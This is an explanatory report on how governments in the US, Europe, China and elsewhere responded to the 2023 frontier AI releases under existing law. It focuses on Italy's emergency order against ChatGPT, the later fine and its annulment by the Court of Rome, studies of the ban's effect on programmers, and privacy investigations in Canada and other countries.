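# How governments responded to frontier AI model releases in 2023, before AI laws were in force

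## The releases of 2023 and the laws they met

Between November 2022 and December 2023, companies in the United States, China and France released artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could hold a conversation, draft an essay or write working computer code. ChatGPT came first, followed by GPT-4, Claude, Bard, Ernie Bot and Llama 2, among others. Almost no country had a law for such systems, so governments used their existing powers and sometimes acted with no legal power. Italy's privacy regulator issued an emergency order. In the United States, a consumer-protection agency demanded documents, senators wrote letters, and the White House negotiated promises from companies before the president signed an executive order. Britain set up a testing programme, China issued administrative rules, and groups of states agreed on international codes.

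### How the models work and how people reach them

All of these products use large language models, which companies train on very large amounts of text. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), such a model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word in a sequence. Meta, Facebook's parent company, trained its largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Parameters are numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve the model's predictions. Their learned values are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further without the developer's involvement.

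A model fresh from this training continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI (2022) described a second stage of training in its launch post for ChatGPT. People wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI trained a "reward model" on the rankings, then adjusted the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. It acknowledged that users could still get round the safeguards.

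OpenAI acknowledged from the start that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", complied with harmful instructions or showed bias. It said the incorrect answers were hard to fix, partly because the second stage of training has no source of truth to check them against. These admissions mattered later because European privacy law requires personal data to be accurate, and consumer law forbids deception, whatever technology a company uses.

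Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Officials have set different thresholds for them, often based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a rough guide to ability. Using models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute, OpenAI could predict how well GPT-4 would do at next-word prediction on a body of the company's own code, but it found some capabilities hard to foresee. Developers therefore rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm. For GPT-4, OpenAI chose more than 50 experts from fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. No AI statute required the company to consult them or act on their findings.

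Most people used the models through a chat service, a web page where the user types and the model answers. ChatGPT opened as a free research preview. Microsoft (2023) added chat to its Bing search engine in February, and in March Baidu (2023), the Chinese search company, let invited users try Ernie Bot. Google responded with Bard, which Hsiao and Collins (2023) called an early experiment in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. OpenAI offered GPT-4 first to paying ChatGPT subscribers, Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*. Bard later ran on Gemini, which Pichai and Hassabis (2023) described in *Introducing Gemini* as Google's largest and most capable model.

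Businesses more often used an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends text to a model and receives the answer. Anthropic, a start-up of former OpenAI researchers, tested Claude with firms such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo before inviting other businesses to request access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude*, 2023). It opened a website to the public only with the next version, Claude 2 (Anthropic, *Claude 2*, 2023). Google moved faster with PaLM 2, unveiling it in May (Ghahramani, *Introducing PaLM 2*, 2023) and offering it to developers the next day (James and Tokumine, *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview*, 2023). OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all developers in July. In November it previewed a successor, GPT-4 Turbo, at a conference (Crouse, *OpenAI DevDay*, 2023). In China, more than 30,000 businesses applied for Baidu's API within two hours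 of the launch event.

When a model is offered through a chat service or an API, its weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can alter the model, refuse a customer or shut the service down. OpenAI, for example, told its first GPT-4 customers that it would update the model automatically and would support the March version only until 14 June.

Open-weight release gives up that control, because the developer publishes the weights for download and nobody can recall them afterwards. Meta shared LLaMA with researchers case by case under a noncommercial licence, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. In July Meta (2023) released the successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Ten weeks later the French start-up Mistral AI went further. It released *Mistral 7B* (2023) under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and told users they could use the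 model without restrictions. Mistral 7B had only 7.3 billion parameters, but it beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark that Mistral AI reported.

A developer can make an AI model available abroad immediately, without a local office or import permit. Anyone with an internet connection can use a chat service hosted in another country unless the developer or a government blocks access, and downloaded weights run on any suitable computer. Still, companies held back from some markets. Google started Bard in the United States and Britain. When it dropped the waiting list in May, it extended the service to 180 countries but left out the EU and Canada, as *Google Adds AI Inside and Out* noted. Anthropic's public chat site for Claude 2 was at first open only to American and British users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot* (2023).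 In December, Google said in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* that the new version would be available in more than 170 countries immediately and in Europe later. China bans ChatGPT, as DW reported when Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the Chinese public.

Such exclusions gave regulators some leverage, because a company that can leave Canada out of a launch can also withdraw from a single country when an authority there orders it to. No authority can get the same result once thousands of people have copied a model file.

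| Date | Release | Developer | Form of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Chat service, free preview | OpenAI |
| 7 February 2023 | Bing with chat | Microsoft | Chat service, preview | Microsoft |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Weights, for approved researchers | Meta |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Chat service for subscribers; API by waiting list | Capelouto; OpenAI |
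| 14 March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic | Chat interface and API, on request | Anthropic |
| 16 March 2023 | Ernie Bot | Baidu | Chat service for invited users; API on application | Baidu |
| 21 March 2023 | Bard | Google | Chat service, US and UK first | Hsiao and Collins |
| 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Google | API, from 11 May | Ghahramani; James and Tokumine |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | Chat service, US and UK; API | Anthropic; SiliconANGLE |
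| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Weights, free for research and commercial use | Meta |
| 31 August 2023 | Ernie Bot, full opening | Baidu | Chat service for the general public | DW |
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | Weights, open-source licence | Mistral AI |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | API, preview for developers | Crouse; OpenAI |
| 6 December 2023 | Gemini | Google | Chat service, through Bard | Pichai and Hassabis; Google |

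Four of these launches fell within eight days in March 2023. Release dates lag behind the technology. GPT-3.5 had finished training in early 2022, months before the public saw what it could do through a free web page. Tech Monitor wrote that GPT-4 seemed to have caught regulators in the US, the UK and the EU off guard.

### The law in March 2023

An AI statute is a law that a legislature passes specifically to govern AI. In March 2023, the US, the UK, the EU and China had no such statute in force for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. S&P Global's *How 4 major governments are regulating generative AI* (2023) cites a Stanford University estimate that countries passed 123 AI-related bills between 2016 and 2022, but that figure includes any law whose text mentioned artificial intelligence, however briefly.

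General laws still applied. Privacy law governs how organisations collect and use information about people, including names in a model's training text and whatever users type into a chatbot. Consumer law forbids companies to mislead their customers or treat them unfairly, and competition law covers mergers and the conduct of dominant firms. Most countries have such laws, of varying strength. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018, binds American companies that operate in the EU, and independent data protection authorities enforce it. The US had no federal equivalent, so much of the early federal response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising and other unfair business practices. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European New School of Digital Studies, told Tech Monitor that the GDPR and "good, old-fashioned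 non-discrimination law" would provide part of the regulation needed.

The EU had come closest to an AI statute. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators were still working on the draft when GPT-4 appeared. The next day, Meyer (2023) called the Commission's approach "somewhat antiquated" in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*. The proposal would ban practices such as social scoring by public authorities and impose strict duties on a precise list of high-risk uses, but it did not deal with general-purpose models. The EU's other institutions were then trying to fill that gap. Canada's government had introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, which lapsed in January 2025 without passing Parliament.

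American federal policy consisted mainly of advice. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has five principles, including safe systems and protection from algorithmic discrimination, but creates no enforceable rights. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for identifying and dealing with the risks of the AI that organisations build or use. That same month Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced a non-binding resolution, written by ChatGPT, calling on Congress to support a comprehensive framework for AI. Andrew Burt of the law firm BNH.AI told Tech Monitor that the most practical outcome in a divided Congress would be a national privacy law with some provisions on automated decisions, though he was not optimistic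 about that either.

Britain planned to set out good practice and leave existing regulators to apply it in their own sectors. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, came back from London with the impression that officials had a clear plan and "just don't actually want to regulate very much". China was a partial exception because its internet regulator could bind companies by administrative rule and had already done so for synthetic media.

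Many regulators also lacked the staff to use the powers they had. In July 2022, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, found "significant readiness gaps" in AI regulation. Hacker said regulators in the EU were only starting to realise they needed to hire computer scientists alongside lawyers.

Whether the absence of new rules was a failure is debatable. Campaigners wanted comprehensive legislation that would place the models under close supervision. Hacker feared a hurried law. He saw a "race to regulate something that the legislators weren't really ready for" in Brussels, and preferred general principles with technology-neutral rules for each sector. Engler thought that officials could adapt much of what they needed from older work on algorithmic discrimination, cybersecurity and online platforms, and he saw their silence on generative AI as a sign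 of responsible policy making. His argument is strong for familiar harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a fraudulent advertisement, but weaker for models with open weights, because the older rules mostly assume that a company can still change or withdraw its product.

### What a government can do without an AI statute

The tools governments had in 2023 differed mainly in what happened if a company refused. A legislator can send a company written questions, but the company may decline to answer. Officials can publish guidance, as NIST did, and hope that organisations adopt it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, with no penalty for breaking it. Pre-release testing, in which a government or another outsider examines a model before the public can use it, depends on the developer's consent unless a law requires it. States can also sign declarations and codes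 of conduct with one another, but these apply to a company only if it chooses to follow them or a state writes them into its own law.

Governments need a legal basis to compel companies to act, but it need not be a law about AI. A US agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to answer questions and hand over documents before any lawsuit, and can ask a court to enforce it. A data protection authority can order a company to stop processing people's data and fine it if it disobeys. An executive order is a US president's directive to federal agencies. It rests on existing law, and a later president can revoke it. It imposes duties on private companies only where a statute gives the president that power. The October 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act for that power, as S&P Global explains. Administrative rules come closest to an AI statute, because a ministry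 or regulator with existing rule-making powers can bind every company in its field.

Voluntary and compulsory instruments overlap in practice. A firm may answer a senator's letter because a congressional committee could later summon its executives, and a consumer protection agency can treat a broken public promise as deception. Compulsory powers extend only as far as the law that confers them. A privacy regulator, for example, can act on the use of personal data but not on whether a model helps someone write malicious software.

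### The call for a pause

Pressure for something broader came from outside government. An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, the day after Bard opened. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that over 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since passed 31,000.

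The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, they wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months developing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked policymakers for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

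The Future of Life Institute answered critics of its open letter in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023. It said the pause would cover only the largest training runs, which few companies could afford, and would leave existing products and most research alone. It argued that six months was too short for rivals abroad to catch up. Its staff believed that the laboratories might welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, which a joint public commitment would relieve. They cited the precedent of biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on rules for them. They also admitted that the letter had spread on social media before its planned release and that pranksters had added names without consent.

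The hardest practical question was what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested a threshold of training compute, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 had taken, so outsiders could not set the threshold with confidence or check whether a company had crossed it. Governments also had no obvious legal means of imposing a moratorium. Privacy and consumer laws govern how companies treat data and customers, but do not limit the size of a training run.

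No government ordered a pause, and PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 all came out within the proposed six months. Their release did not in itself breach the proposal, which concerned only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute had described the letter partly as a way to build political will for slower reforms. It had some early success in this when UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, used the letter to press member states to move faster on AI ethics principles they had already adopted. In September 2025 the institute hosted a more sweeping appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

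In the same week as the 2023 letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, asked the FTC to stop new GPT releases. Its complaint was narrower than the letter because it concerned only one company's products, and the FTC could already investigate that company under consumer law.

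## Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, used existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it four weeks later, after giving people more information about how it used their data and new ways to object. In 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, ruling that the case belonged to the Irish regulator. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

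### The data leak and the order of 30 March

The case began with a software fault on 20 March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. The fault also exposed the names and email addresses of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, along with the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, describes the fault in detail. Errors in a few lines of code, rather than a break-in, had duplicated some of the traffic between users and the model and sent it to the wrong people. OpenAI found the bug in an open-source library and fixed it the same day. Over nine hours it had affected 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active at the time, including 440 people in Italy.

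The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report such a leak to the competent authority. OpenAI met that deadline in Ireland, where it was about to set up a subsidiary, and assumed that the Irish regulator would tell the others. OpenAI did not notify the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative.

The order followed ten days after the leak but dealt with much broader matters. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds:

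- OpenAI gave no proper notice to the people whose data it collected, whether or not they used ChatGPT.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data and training its models on them.
- The personal data in ChatGPT's answers were not always accurate.
- OpenAI did not check ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13, so younger children could receive answers unsuited to their development.

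The question of legal basis mattered most for the technology. The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six bases, including consent and the performance of a contract with the person. An organisation may also rely on a "legitimate interest", such as developing a product, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. OpenAI had trained its models on text from across the web, which mentions many people who had neither given consent nor signed a contract. If regulators had rejected legitimate interest, the company would have had hardly any lawful way to use such text.

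The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued order no. 112 alone under an urgency procedure. He used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows temporary and permanent bans on processing. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The authority's board ratified the order on 8 April. The Garante addressed the order to OpenAI, not to internet providers, and the company blocked users in Italy itself. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users there that March.

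### The nine conditions

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, and its executives met the authority's board by video call two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the ban. The Garante responded with order no. 114, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions. The ban would be suspended once OpenAI had met the first seven, due by 30 April. The Garante explained in a press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), that the matter would then no longer be urgent but its investigation would continue.

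The table lists the conditions beside the steps OpenAI reported to the Garante. In the last column, the breach of the ninth condition is the Garante's own finding, and the other entries come from comparing the order's wording with OpenAI's replies.

| No. | Condition | Deadline (2023) | OpenAI's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | New text in its privacy policy and help pages | Met |
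| 2 | Let people, including non-users, object to training on data about them from other sources | 30 April | An online form for people in Europe | Met |
| 3 | Let people correct false data about them or, where that is impossible, have the data erased | 30 April | An email address and the same form, while research on correction continued | Met in part |
| 4 | Show the notice before registration, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Links on the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up window | Met |
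| 5 | Stop citing contract as the basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest | Met |
| 6 | Let users opt out of training on their conversations | 30 April | An opt-out form | Met |
| 7 | Add an age gate that excludes minors by declared age | 30 April | Excluded under-13s; let in older minors who declared a parent's consent | Met in part |
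| 8 | Submit a plan for verifying ages, then carry it out | 31 May for the plan; 30 September for its start | Proposed options on 31 May; chose a contractor on 29 September | Met in part |
| 9 | Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper items without prior agreement | Breach |

OpenAI reported on the first seven conditions on 28 April. The Garante announced ChatGPT's return the same day, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

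The Garante's intervention most clearly benefited people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI later confirmed to the authority that these people at first had no way to object to the use of their data, and that it introduced one after the authority intervened. The Garante had demanded this "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered its objection form across Europe. However, none of the nine conditions required the company to retrain a model or start again with different data.

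False statements proved harder to correct because a language model's knowledge is spread across its weights, so engineers cannot simply look up a person's record and amend it. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it tried to correct errors through further training where it could. Where that failed, it stopped ChatGPT from giving out any information about the person. It handled deletion requests similarly, by keeping the data out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training of future models. Someone whom ChatGPT had wrongly described could therefore have the false answers blocked, but could not count on having them corrected. The Garante's order allowed erasure as a fallback, but filtering answers leaves the existing weights unchanged.

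The Garante's wording required an age gate that excluded everyone who declared an age under 18, but OpenAI's gate turned away only those under 13. A child could also get through by entering a false date of birth. The Garante still let ChatGPT return, and later counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

Age verification was meant to close that gap. In May OpenAI proposed five methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and checks by an outside firm, and noted that Europe had no agreed standard. The Garante told the company to choose. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI named Yoti, an age-verification company. Yoti would estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or examine an identity document, and would send OpenAI only the result. By 20 November, after a short trial, OpenAI had revised the methods and added a credit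 card check. The system applied only in Italy. OpenAI maintained throughout that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required it to verify ages.

OpenAI and the Garante openly disagreed about the information campaign. On 15 May, the day of the deadline, *La Repubblica* published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI bought space in that newspaper and in *La Stampa*. OpenAI also published a web page and proposed making an educational video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition" because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered to run messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante said the plans were below expectations and refused to lend its logo.

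OpenAI described the dispute as a misunderstanding. In early 2023 it had fewer than 400 employees, no marketing department, and about a month to organise a national campaign. The Garante replied in its 2024 decision that a company must have resources to match its activities. It added that the campaign was too brief to reach the public, especially people who had never used ChatGPT and would not otherwise hear of their rights.

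The timing of the conditions helps to explain these results. OpenAI had a strong reason to meet the first seven, because Italians could not use ChatGPT until it did. The campaign and age verification were due after the service returned. The Garante had kept the right to take further urgent measures, but it dealt with the campaign through a fine 18 months later rather than closing ChatGPT again.

### What the ban did to Italian programmers

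The closure gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the effect of ChatGPT, because everyone in Italy lost access at once while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Three studies used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which logs the time of every public action. They compared the change in activity among Italian users with the change among users elsewhere over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affect all the countries equally, but it can mislead if something else changes in only one of them.

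Within three weeks of the order, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. The paper compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France.

The 50% refers only to the chance that users who named a company or other organisation in their profile published a release. A release is a finished version of a program for others to install. On an average day 2.4% of these users published one, and in Italy that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points. The Italian sample had about 960 such users, so the drop amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in broader measures of these users' activity, such as the number of code changes, or in any measure among users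 who named no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have stronger evidence that Italians looked for ways round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the level they estimated from other EU countries. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had published less because they were busy restoring their access, but the data do not show how programmers spent their time.

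A year later the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. This time they mainly recorded whether a user had done any productive work on a given day. They found no significant effect on output across all users, but Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and tasks that programmers work through. The share of users who closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or about a third.

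Less experienced users, defined as those with accounts from 2017 or later, became more productive without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this happened because ChatGPT often gave wrong code and beginners could not spot the errors. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They concede that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

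Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite over a longer period. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. When Italians lost ChatGPT, their productivity, a combined measure of new projects, saved code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and joining discussions rose by 9.6%. Beginners' productivity gained most from having ChatGPT.

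| Study | Users | Countries compared with Italy | Period | Main result for output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Chance of a release down about 50%, only among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall effect; beginners more active |
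| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity down 6.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted and for how long. A release often comes at the end of weeks of work, so a drop in releases over two days may only mean that people postponed them. A measure of whether someone worked at all on a given day misses changes in how much they did. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to show the effect of losing a tool, because software is developed through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. But their longer period also leaves more time for unrelated events in one country to affect the figures.

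The data also do not identify who used ChatGPT, so each estimate averages people who relied on it, people who had never tried it, and people who reached it through a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their figures as a lower bound, while Bonabi's team concluded from its checks that VPNs and rival tools had made little difference. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky also count Bard and Claude among the alternatives, but neither was yet open to the general public there.

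Together, the studies suggest a modest loss of output that became visible over weeks, and they give little evidence of a collapse. The effect on beginners is still disputed. The studies cover only programmers who work in public, a small part of ChatGPT's Italian users.

### The fine of November 2024

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It sent OpenAI questions in April and October 2023. OpenAI answered that more than 99% of the data for the main stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. The company said it left out sites with large amounts of personal data but could not exclude personal information altogether, because a model needs it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

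The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, heard the company in April and adopted its decision on 2 November. It published the decision on 20 December. The €15 million had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to identify a legal basis for training before launch, to inform people properly and to check ages.
- €5.68 million for the information campaign.
- €320,000 for failing to report the leak to the Garante.

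OpenAI and the Garante disagreed about when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT, and therefore when OpenAI needed a legal basis. OpenAI said that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview without planning a major consumer service, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and begun to use it as a service. The Garante answered that the test was whether a company intended to offer a service, and that OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world on 30 November 2022. It held that OpenAI had to have a legal basis by that date and be able to prove it. OpenAI's first draft assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months later.

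The charge was therefore about missing preparation and paperwork. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data from the web, the question with the widest consequences for other developers. It considered the matter ongoing and left it to the Irish regulator.

The Garante found that OpenAI's privacy policy of March 2023 was available only in English and did not explain that the company trained models on personal data. OpenAI said it had described its work in more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications since 2016. The Garante thought an average person was very unlikely to seek these out, especially someone who had never used ChatGPT.

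During the proceedings, the Garante dropped the part of the charge about children that concerned their consent to data processing, because OpenAI had relied on its contract with users, not on consent. It upheld the rest of the charge. OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17, but until 30 March 2023 the company had no way to check that a parent had given it.

Accuracy had been one of the four grounds for the emergency order, but the Garante did not base the fine on it. OpenAI argued that it warned users about errors and that ChatGPT made fewer of them than its main competitors. The Garante considered the legal question far from settled, and a European task force on ChatGPT had concluded in May 2024 that warnings alone were not enough. Because ChatGPT was still producing false statements about people, the Garante classed accuracy, too, as a continuing matter for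 Ireland.

The fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of about $1.03 billion. The GDPR allows up to 4% for the most serious breaches, or about €38 million in this case. The Garante gave OpenAI credit for the changes it had made since April 2023. It also ordered the company to run a new six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

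### The judgment of the Court of Rome

In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a financial guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case on the first alone, that the Garante was the wrong authority.

The objection concerned the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company has an establishment in the EU and its use of data affects people in several member states, the lead authority is that of the country where the company has its main or only establishment. The lead authority works with the other authorities concerned, but the company deals with only one regulator. A company with no establishment in the EU cannot use the rule, so each national authority may act against it on its own territory.

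OpenAI's legal position changed while the Garante was investigating. It set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order. The Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment under the GDPR on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought its charges and more than eight months before it imposed the fine.

The GDPR does not specify what happens to a case when a company's establishment changes partway through. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a 2019 opinion that a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. Both sides relied on the opinion but read it differently.

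The Garante had kept the completed breaches and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. It argued that the rules in force at the time of a breach should decide who could punish it. OpenAI's failure to report the leak, for example, was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed and the company had no recognised establishment in the EU. The Garante also noted that the Board had described the problem of jurisdiction as mainly concerning continuing breaches.

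OpenAI replied that the GDPR contains no such distinction. In its view, the situation at the time of the final decision determined which authority was competent, and by November 2024 that was the Irish regulator. It added that nobody could reliably predict which breaches an authority would call completed. Other European authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

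Colla agreed with OpenAI. She accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the case in January 2024, but held that it should have passed the case on as soon as Ireland recognised the establishment. She held that the word "mainly" did not limit the Board's opinion to continuing breaches, which were only more likely to overlap with a company's move because they last longer. She also saw a logical problem in the Garante's test, because a court must settle which authority is competent before it looks at the substance, but the test would require it to examine each breach first to find out whether it had ended. The test had also split one investigation between two regulators, which the one-stop-shop rule exists to prevent.

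This reading gives companies a clear rule, but it also lets a company under investigation move its case to another country by creating a genuine establishment there before the first authority reaches a decision. The Garante had spent 19 months on the case, and the fine failed because of an event unrelated to OpenAI's conduct towards Italians.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR or rule on the two orders of 2023, since OpenAI had challenged only the decision of November 2024. There was no lead authority when the Garante issued those orders. Even where there is one, Article 66 of the GDPR lets other national authorities take provisional measures if people's rights need urgent protection. Colla mentioned this exception but found it irrelevant to the fine. Italy could therefore still impose a ban like that of March 2023 on a company with an Irish establishment, but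 as a rule the Irish authority would make the final decision and impose any fine.

The judgment also cancelled the order for a new information campaign and released OpenAI's guarantee. Each side had to pay its own costs because the legal questions were new. Digital Policy Alert lists no appeal or other step after the judgment, though that does not rule one out. The Rome case did not cover the questions about accuracy and legitimate interest, which the Garante had already sent to Ireland.

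## Privacy regulators in other countries

Other privacy regulators examined ChatGPT under laws similar to Italy's and left it online. Japan's regulator warned OpenAI, South Korea's fined it about $3,000, and four Canadian regulators ran a three-year investigation. European authorities coordinated their inquiries through a task force. Google postponed the EU launch of Bard after Ireland's regulator raised questions.

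| Regulator | Trigger | Legal power | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal and three provinces) | A complaint in April 2023 | Federal and provincial privacy acts | Less data collection, valid consent, better access and correction | Found breaches in May 2026; OpenAI changed its newer models |
| Japan | The spread of generative AI | Guidance under the national privacy act | No sensitive data without consent; a notice in Japanese | Warning in June 2023 |
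| South Korea | The March 2023 data leak | National privacy act | Prompt reports of leaks; changes to policies and sign-up | Fine of 3.6 million won and recommendations |
| Ireland | Google's plan to launch Bard in the EU | GDPR, as lead authority | A briefing and a risk assessment | Launch a month later, with changes |
| Spain | Own initiative, two weeks after Italy's order | GDPR powers of investigation | Information from OpenAI | No published decision by March 2026 |
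| Poland | A complaint about invented biographical details | GDPR powers of investigation | Information from OpenAI | No published decision by March 2026 |

### Canada's three-year investigation

In April 2023 a person complained to Canada's federal privacy commissioner that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. In May the commissioner closed that complaint and opened a wider investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

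The regulators studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, interviewed OpenAI employees and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory as ordinary users would. They asked to examine the company's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The regulators therefore relied heavily on OpenAI's written account of how it had trained the models.

OpenAI argued that Canada's privacy regulators had no jurisdiction over anything it did before 30 November 2022, because until then it had no service, office or staff in Canada. This would have excluded the training of GPT-3.5 from their jurisdiction. The regulators rejected the argument because OpenAI had used information about people in Canada to build the product it later sold there, and they considered the training inseparable from the sale.

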